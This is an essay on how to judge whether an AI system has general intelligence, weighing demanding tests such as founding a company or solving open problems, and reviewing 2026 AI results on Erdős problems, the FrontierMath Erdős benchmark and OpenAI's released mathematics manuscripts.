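Steven Byrnes, who argued that a general intelligence could build whatever specialist it needed, pointed out that current AI can't found a company by itself and grow it over several years to $1 billion in annual revenue. When a reader took the ability to do this as part of his definition of AGI, Byrnes explained that it was only an example of something AI couldn't yet do.

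He chose the example of the company because the failure is so obvious. Some people, he says, look at Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, and wonder what could be left once a machine can answer them all. They conclude that such a machine would be superintelligent. He wanted the example to show them how much room remains above current AI.

The example works well for that purpose. The people he has in mind believe that nothing lies beyond the exam, so a single achievement beyond it is enough to refute them, even if only one human has managed it.

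The reader objected that most people couldn't build such a company. They argued that nearly everyone can work out things they don't know, but some people do it much better than others, and Byrnes's example requires far more of this ability than most people have. If 10,000 people alive today had founded companies of this size, that would be one person in 800,000. Making the example a necessary condition for general intelligence would therefore exclude almost everyone. Byrnes doesn't use it that way, but anyone who repeats it without his explanation might.

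A company's success also depends on luck. Suppose a very able founder succeeds once in a hundred attempts. A machine with the same ability would have about a 90 per cent chance of failing ten times in a row, so ten failures would be weak evidence that it was less able than the founder.

### The Marcus and Brundage bet

In December 2024 Gary Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, who had worked on AI policy at OpenAI. They listed ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. The bet has more than a year left to run.

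The tasks vary widely in difficulty. One is to follow the plot of a new film and know when to laugh, which most adults can do. Others require professional skill, such as writing a persuasive legal brief without inventing any cases. Three would be beyond nearly everyone: writing Pulitzer-caliber books, writing Oscar-caliber screenplays, and making Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries.

If AI did everything on the list except those three tasks, it would score seven and Brundage would lose, so he needs it to succeed at at least one prize-level task. That requirement is fair in a bet about how fast AI will improve, and both men knew the terms when they accepted. It would be a bad definition of general intelligence, because hardly any individual human could meet it.

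The bet has two advantages over most demanding examples. Its list of ten tasks is fixed, so neither side can add another after a surprising success. The pass mark is eight out of ten, so no single task is required.

### Too easy or too hard

In the comments on his essay about general intelligence, Ruthenis considers a test very similar to Hassabis's. Testers would train an AI on everything people knew up to some date, then see whether it could repeat the discoveries people made over the following years. He doubts that anyone could choose the right period.

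If the period is short, the training data may already contain most of the thinking behind the later discoveries. Suppose a discovery combines an insight from physics with advanced knowledge of biology. A biologist who doesn't know the insight has to work it out from first principles. A language model has been trained on both literatures, so it may only need to combine them. The discovery would therefore show original thought in the biologist, but not necessarily in the model.

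If the period is long, such as 1940 to 2020, combining known ideas won't be enough. But most people would also fail, so the test would detect only genius. Ruthenis accepts that an intermediate period might avoid both problems, but he sees no reliable way to find it.

A commenter suggests removing a single field from the training data instead. The tester could leave out complexity theory, which studies how much computing different problems require, and then show the AI the problems that led people to invent it. The tester could adjust the difficulty by choosing how many of the field's early ideas to give the AI. Removing a whole field from modern text would be difficult, for the same reason that later knowledge leaks into historical models.

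The commenter expects such tests to give significant evidence, not proof, which makes Ruthenis's dilemma less severe. The table uses invented probabilities to show how three tests might change the odds that a system is general.

| Test | Chance that a general system passes | Chance that another system passes | A pass multiplies the odds by | A failure divides the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch milk from an unfamiliar shop | 95% | 30% | 3.2 | 14 |
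| Learn an unfamiliar job in a month | 60% | 5% | 12 | 2.4 |
| Find general relativity | 0.1% | 0.001% | 100 | 1.001 |

Failing to fetch the milk is strong evidence that a system lacks generality, while failing to discover general relativity is practically no evidence of that. Discovering general relativity would be strong evidence for generality, but fetching the milk would be practically none. An easy test is therefore useful for ruling systems out, and a very hard test is useful only when a system passes it, which is rare.

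Two tests of medium difficulty can give stronger evidence of generality than one that only a genius could pass. If learning one unfamiliar job raises the odds that a system is general by a factor of 12, learning two raises them by a factor of 12 × 12 = 144, provided the results are independent. But if the same shortcut works for both jobs, the second pass adds very little evidence, so the jobs should be as different as possible.

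### Tiers of evidence

Chen and colleagues also avoid relying on a single decisive test. Johnson describes three tiers of evidence, each more demanding than the one before:

- The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- The expert tier requires gold medals at olympiads, problem solving at PhD level in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

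They hold that the best language models already meet the first two tiers. Few humans reach the third, so they argue that a machine doesn't have to reach it either. The Einstein test belongs in this third tier. Passing it would be impressive, but failing it would be little evidence that a machine lacks general intelligence.

This is a sensible answer to the problem of difficulty because it resembles how we judge people. We don't expect someone to produce a new theory of gravity before we call her intelligent. But the tiers don't resolve Ruthenis's other worry, that a machine may pass a test using a method that wouldn't work on other tasks. Johnson reports that judges in a 2025 Turing test took the language model GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent of the time, much more often than they took the real humans for human. If a machine can seem more human than humans do, the judges must be relying on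 signs that a machine can produce without being like a person in other ways. Gold medals have a similar weakness, since developers can train a model on many old competition problems.

### What success doesn't reveal

The least certain numbers in the table are the chances that a system without general intelligence would pass. Roitblat warns that we can't infer how a system succeeded from its success alone. It is a fallacy to conclude that a system is a general intelligence because it passed a test that a general intelligence would pass. Similarly, a student who gets a perfect exam score may have known the subject or seen the answer key.

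One test of common sense is to work out who "they" are in the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", and again when "feared" is replaced with "advocated". People use their knowledge of councils and protests. A program might instead have learned that "feared" appears more often near "councilmen" and "advocated" near "demonstrators", which would also give it the right answers.

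Success on a benchmark can't prove that a system is general, but it is evidence of generality if general systems are more likely than others to succeed. Roitblat therefore goes too far in concluding that benchmarks are of no value for inferring general intelligence as the cause of a correct answer. Someone who finds the cookies missing and crumbs on one child's sleeve has good reason to question that child first, even though the crumbs don't prove the child took them.

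A tester can also choose tasks on which different methods give different results. Roitblat describes a chessboard with two opposite corners missing, which leaves 62 squares, and asks whether 31 dominoes can cover it. Trying every arrangement would answer the question, but it is quicker to notice that each domino covers one square of each colour, while the missing corners are the same colour, so the dominoes can't cover the board.

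On an ordinary board, a fast computer can get the answer by trying every arrangement or by using the argument about colours. On a bigger board, trying every arrangement soon becomes hopeless. A complete eight-by-eight board has about 13 million different coverings, and a twelve-by-twelve board has about 5 × 10^16. The colour argument works immediately at either size. A system that solves the small board and then quickly solves a very large one can't be trying every arrangement, but it may have read the argument somewhere. To guard against that, the tester needs a puzzle that no book discusses.

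Failure doesn't reveal its cause either. GPT-5.6 Sol seemed very poor at learning new games until OpenAI restored its memory between moves.

### Conditions for a fair test

A tester should find out how people do on the same task. The symphony, the Einstein test and the billion-dollar company all fail as necessary conditions because most people couldn't meet them. If a company says its system is as capable as a typical adult, the tester should compare it with typical adults. If the company says the system matches the best physicists, it is reasonable to ask for general relativity. Every candidate should also face the same questions, since a critic who designs different questions around each one's weaknesses can make them all fail.

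The tester should also state what resources the machine had. GPT-1900 learned from only 22 billion tokens because few texts survive from before 1900, so its failures might come from a lack of data. A founder needs money, staff and several years. A machine with a bank account and permission to hire people has a very different task from one that can only give advice, so a report that a machine "couldn't build a company" means little unless it includes these details.

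A candidate for general intelligence needs time to learn what a demanding problem requires. In 1911 Einstein didn't know the mathematics of curved spaces that general relativity would require. His friend Marcel Grossmann pointed him to it in 1912, and he needed about three more years to find the final equations. A model that has to answer in one session, with no chance to study or keep its notes, takes a much harder test than Einstein did. If someone claims only that a machine can learn to do X, its failure to do X on the first day doesn't refute the claim.

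Finally, the tester should fix the criterion before seeing any answers. "Come up with general relativity" leaves open whether a different theory with similar predictions would pass. The tester could require the theory to explain the 43 arcseconds per century by which Mercury's orbit departs from Newton's predictions, and to correctly predict how much the Sun bends starlight. Einstein's 1911 paper gave only half the true value for the bending. The researchers who tested models in invented worlds registered their plans in advance, used two judges for each answer and had people audit the verdicts. The criterion should cover methods too. Turing noticed that when he described how a machine might do one of the things on his list, people tended to find the method "rather base" and remained unimpressed. Critics who would reject a method, such as searching through every possibility, should say so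 before the machine succeeds.

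## What solving an open problem shows

The strictest form of the test requires a general intelligence to settle famous open problems, such as the Riemann hypothesis, as soon as someone switches it on. In 2026, AI systems began to settle well-known open problems, so we can now ask what a success shows as well as what a failure shows.

### Open problems as a requirement

Requiring a general intelligence to have solved a problem that is still open would exclude everyone, since nobody has solved one. A critic could instead require it to have solved a famous problem that was open until then. Andrew Wiles would qualify, since he proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, more than 350 years after Fermat stated it, but almost nobody else would. Even Wiles wouldn't have qualified when he first read about the theorem as a boy, because he needed a mathematical education and years of work before he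 could prove it.

The difficulty of a problem is also hard to judge from its statement. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is still open, but a very similar claim, that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes, has been proved. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* recounts that Harald Helfgott announced a proof in 2013 and repaired it over the following years. His argument grew to more than 500 pages, and a computer check confirmed it only in November 2026.

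Some open problems may be impossible for anyone to solve. The usual axioms may neither prove nor refute a conjecture, or its shortest proof may be too long for any physical machine to write down. Failure on such a problem should count against a system no more than failure at an undecidable or infeasible task does, but nobody can tell in advance that a problem is of this kind.

### A narrow program that solved one

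As a sufficient condition, the demand has had a counterexample since 1996. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins asked whether three equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "or" and "not". Two of them say that the order and grouping of the terms in a sum don't matter. The third is

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

If + means "or" and n means "not", the equation is true in ordinary logic. Robbins wanted to know whether, conversely, everything that obeys the three equations is a Boolean algebra. He couldn't prove it, and neither could Alfred Tarski, one of the leading logicians of the twentieth century.

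William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory gave the problem to EQP, a program he had written to derive equations from other equations. EQP found a proof after searching for about eight days. EQP had some human help, because Steve Winker had already shown that deriving any of several simpler conditions would be enough, and EQP derived one of them.

EQP solved a problem that had been open for some sixty years, but it could do nothing else of note. It couldn't read a geometry question unless somebody first turned it into equations, and it couldn't learn to read one without that help. Solving a famous open problem therefore doesn't prove that a system is general, any more than winning at chess does. A more convincing test would require a system to solve problems in many fields without having been built for any of them.

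### The unit-distance conjecture

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with a spacing of 1, a point away from the edges has four neighbours at that distance. If the spacing shrinks to one-fifth, it has twelve, because points three steps away in one direction and four in the other are also one unit away (3² + 4² = 5²). Finer grids do better, but the number of neighbours grows very slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. He proposed that for any exponent above 1, however close to 1, the number of pairs stays below n raised to that exponent once n is large enough.

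In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its unreleased models had disproved Erdős's conjecture. For some fixed exponent above 1, there are arrangements of ever more points that exceed Erdős's limit. People had tried to find such arrangements before. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman had tried to disprove the conjecture and failed.

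OpenAI gave several mathematicians early access to the result. Mentat's *The redemption proof* (2026), a page on a curated news site, reports that there were nine and that Thomas Bloom signed a paper verifying the result. Bloom, who runs the main online catalogue of Erdős's problems, is a credible witness because he had shown that an earlier claim was false. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* recounts Bloom's reply that "open" on his website meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed.

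A computer has also verified the disproof in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs so that a machine can check every step. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the original argument took 18 pages and the Lean version took 1.2 million lines. Most of the difference comes from one deep theorem that the original cites without proving, but that Lean's library didn't yet contain.

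### Sixty-eight problems on a fixed budget

Companies that announce a solution seldom say how many problems their model failed to solve, how much they spent or how much their staff helped. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, built a benchmark to supply those figures. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes how Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 unsolved Erdős problems in his catalogue. He wanted the most interesting and apparently difficult ones, where any solution by a person would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

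Each AI model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. It works without human guidance or internet access, using standard mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 papers. To succeed, it must submit a Lean proof of the conjecture or of its negation. An independent checker confirms that the model has proved the right statement and hasn't added any assumptions.

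A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch then made further attempts with Astra, often with more money, and these raised its total to five.

| Problem, by its number in Bloom's catalogue | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: how small numbers can be if all their subsets have different sums | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
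| 74: whether a network that is almost two-colourable can need infinitely many colours | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126: how many primes must divide the pairwise sums of n numbers | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548: whether a network with enough links must contain every tree of a given size | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571: which growth rates are possible for networks that avoid a given pattern | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

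Erdős posed Problem 1 in 1931. It concerns sets of n positive whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 form such a set, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is 7 rather than 8. Erdős asked whether the largest number must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra showed that the answer is no, because for any fraction, however small, some set has a largest number below that fraction of 2^n.

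### What more money bought

Astra first disproved Problem 1 during the benchmark run, but Epoch doesn't count that disproof. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch's software used those of an older model, which were about half as high. As a result, attempts that should have stopped at $300 ran to more than $540. The disproof cost $405 at the correct prices, so Astra failed under the rules, though it would have succeeded with a limit of $500.

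A test's result also depends on the time limit and the number of attempts. Astra's fastest solution to any of the five problems took five hours, so a tester who stopped every attempt after four hours would have recorded no solutions. If Astra has a one in three chance of solving Problem 548 on each attempt, a tester who allows only one attempt will probably conclude that it can't solve the problem.

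Extra spending soon brought smaller returns. The benchmark run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 for each counted solution. Across all attempts, Epoch AI spent over $220,000 on five solutions, or about $44,000 each. Some of that money went on solving the same problems again, but most of the list remained unsolved. Epoch made 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems, and all of them failed. If Astra had a one-in-three chance of success each time, the probability of 172 failures would be about one in 10^30. With a 1 per cent chance, it would be about 18 per cent. More attempts at the same budget might therefore add an occasional solution, but they wouldn't solve every problem on the list.

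The results look worse than the mathematics behind them because everything must be written in Lean. A model might find a correct argument but run out of money while formalising it. For the unit-distance disproof, it would have had to write most of those 1.2 million lines.

Some of the 63 remaining problems soon turned out to be within AI's reach. The benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October. Many of those solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

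### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results in fields from number theory and geometry to theoretical computer science. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result cost about as much as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium chatbot. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly estimate this at $100 to $1,000, which is close to Epoch's budget. The new model's success with Erdős's problems is therefore due more to the model itself, and perhaps to not having to formalise every proof, than to a larger budget.

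The model attempted about 4,000 problems, and OpenAI claims results on roughly 9 per cent of them. Leech and colleagues report that the company claims full solutions for 63 per cent of the 372 families and solutions to special cases for another 27 per cent.

About 156 of the main results, or 42 per cent, have complete Lean proofs (Quanta's figure is about a third). Confidence in the other 216 or so depends on people reading the manuscripts. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction on which the other two depended. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses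 and citations.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports his view and very mixed opinions of the writing. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some texts as AI rubbish that he would probably have deleted if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the papers he looked at cited other mathematicians better than before. Badly written proofs take longer to check, so it may be a long time before anyone knows how many of the 216 are sound.

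Human mathematics contains errors too. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, fills tens of thousands of pages. According to Quanta Magazine, the startup Axiom Math found 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 published papers when it formalised the classification in November. By comparison, three withdrawals and 14 repairs among OpenAI's 722 manuscripts aren't alarming, though mathematicians have had only weeks to examine these manuscripts and decades to examine the older papers.

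### What a Lean proof guarantees

Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from the axioms, but not that somebody translated the original problem correctly. In October Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet compared the formal statements in OpenAI's release with the problems they were supposed to express.

One of the most important results concerns the Riemann hypothesis. Certain zeros of a function all lie in a strip of width 1, and the hypothesis places them exactly on its centre line. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros only in a thin, narrowing sliver along the edges. OpenAI's manuscript rules them out in an eighth of the strip on each side. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses the Lean library's own definition of the function, which leaves little room for a mistranslation. If the result is right, it is a huge advance, but the Riemann hypothesis remains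 open. The result also took more than the usual procedure. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* lists it as an exception to the three-hour average and adds that people edited the text.

Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with integer coefficients, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. Another manuscript claims that the same is true for solutions in fractions. A system that proved this would have shown that it can't solve every problem. But the argument relies on two other results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote.

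A formal proof can also differ from the paper it accompanies. In September OpenAI published a solution to a case of the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion and carries a $1 million prize. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues found that the Lean code doesn't match the argument in the paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who were also working on the problem, allege that OpenAI accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies. Lean can't settle that dispute because it only checks whether a proof is valid, not where the ideas came from.

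Later in October, OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang-Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. The company kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. A claim like this adds little evidence until outsiders can read the proof or check it in Lean.

### How much of the work was the model's

The case for generality is stronger if the model did the work alone. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every manuscript came from one prompt to one agent. Sutherland replies in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that people should treat this claim as unverified until they can use the model and reproduce its results. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results.

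Earlier claims give some reason for his caution. In August, OpenAI announced ten other results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly, although OpenAI had said there had been no progress on the problems for at least a decade. Mathematicians often combine published ideas, and doing so can still be good research. But a system that finishes someone else's nearly complete argument has shown less than one that starts from nothing. Even specialists may need months to tell which of these a system has done.

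Choosing the question is another part of the work. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their benchmark tests only whether a model can solve problems, while Erdős was just as famous for posing them. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the statements of crucial lemmas is often much harder than proving them. OpenAI's model may do some of this. Several mathematicians thought some of its questions were too specialised, or too contrary to expert opinion, for anyone at OpenAI to have asked, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. Scientific American asked OpenAI about this but got no answer.

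### Whether mathematical ability carries over

A computer can check the answer to a mathematical problem, but it can't check most other work, such as a school's plan for next year. Developers can therefore reward a model for each correct proof during training, and the model can test its own attempts and discard the bad ones. An OpenAI researcher who worked on a model that reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems told Scientific American that the tasks relevant to AGI would be more loosely specified and harder to judge.

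*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) describes two case studies of this looser kind of work, in which AI agents tried to answer research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, and the agents weren't using the model that wrote OpenAI's manuscripts. The cases do illustrate that an agent can complete every technical step without answering the research question well.

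A single model can also score differently in different fields. Epoch AI's *AI in math* gives GPT-6 Astra a record 170 on an index of mathematical benchmarks. On the corresponding index for software engineering, Astra scores 164, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Astra's gap between the two fields is small, but computers can check much of the work in both, so it doesn't show how large the gap might be for teaching or management.

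OpenAI argues that the ability carries over. When it announced the unit-distance result, it claimed that better mathematical reasoning makes AI a stronger research partner and that the same abilities matter in other fields. The company has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument has some force. To write a long proof, a system has to keep many steps consistent, notice when an approach is failing and decide what to try next. Engineers and lawyers need to do these things too. Unlike EQP, the systems that now solve open problems weren't built around one kind of equation. The Decoder reports that OpenAI developed its 2025 olympiad model as a general-purpose reasoning system, although experts questioned how far the result would generalise.

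The best evidence of breadth comes from results outside mathematics. Astra also learned to play unfamiliar video games almost perfectly when its harness preserved its memory, whereas EQP couldn't have played them at all. Proving a theorem and mastering a game is stronger evidence of a system's generality than proving two theorems, because a method that works only for proofs couldn't master the game.

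### How much to conclude from a success or a failure

Solving an open problem is stronger evidence that a system is general if other kinds of system were unlikely to solve it. Suppose a general system has a 3 per cent chance of solving any one of Bloom's 68 problems, and a system that isn't general has a 1 per cent chance. Both numbers are guesses, although 3 per cent is close to Astra's rate. Solving one problem would then triple the odds that a system is general, while failing to solve one would lower them by about 2 per cent.

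Someone who knew only about Astra's two solutions would multiply the odds by nine. Taking the 66 failures into account lowers that factor to about 2.3, if the results are independent, because many small reductions add up. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that its model failed to solve, which would help mathematicians and anyone who wants to use the successes as evidence about AGI.

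The 1 per cent figure is the weakest part of this calculation. If developers can train a system to be excellent at mathematics and poor at everything else, it might be as likely as a general system to solve such problems, in which case a solution would not be evidence of generality.

A single failure barely matters on any reasonable choice of numbers. In July 2026 Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem about polynomials, and said he had found it using Claude Fable 5. When Epoch ran the same model on Bloom's list, with no mathematician guiding it and a budget of $300 per problem, it solved none of the 68.
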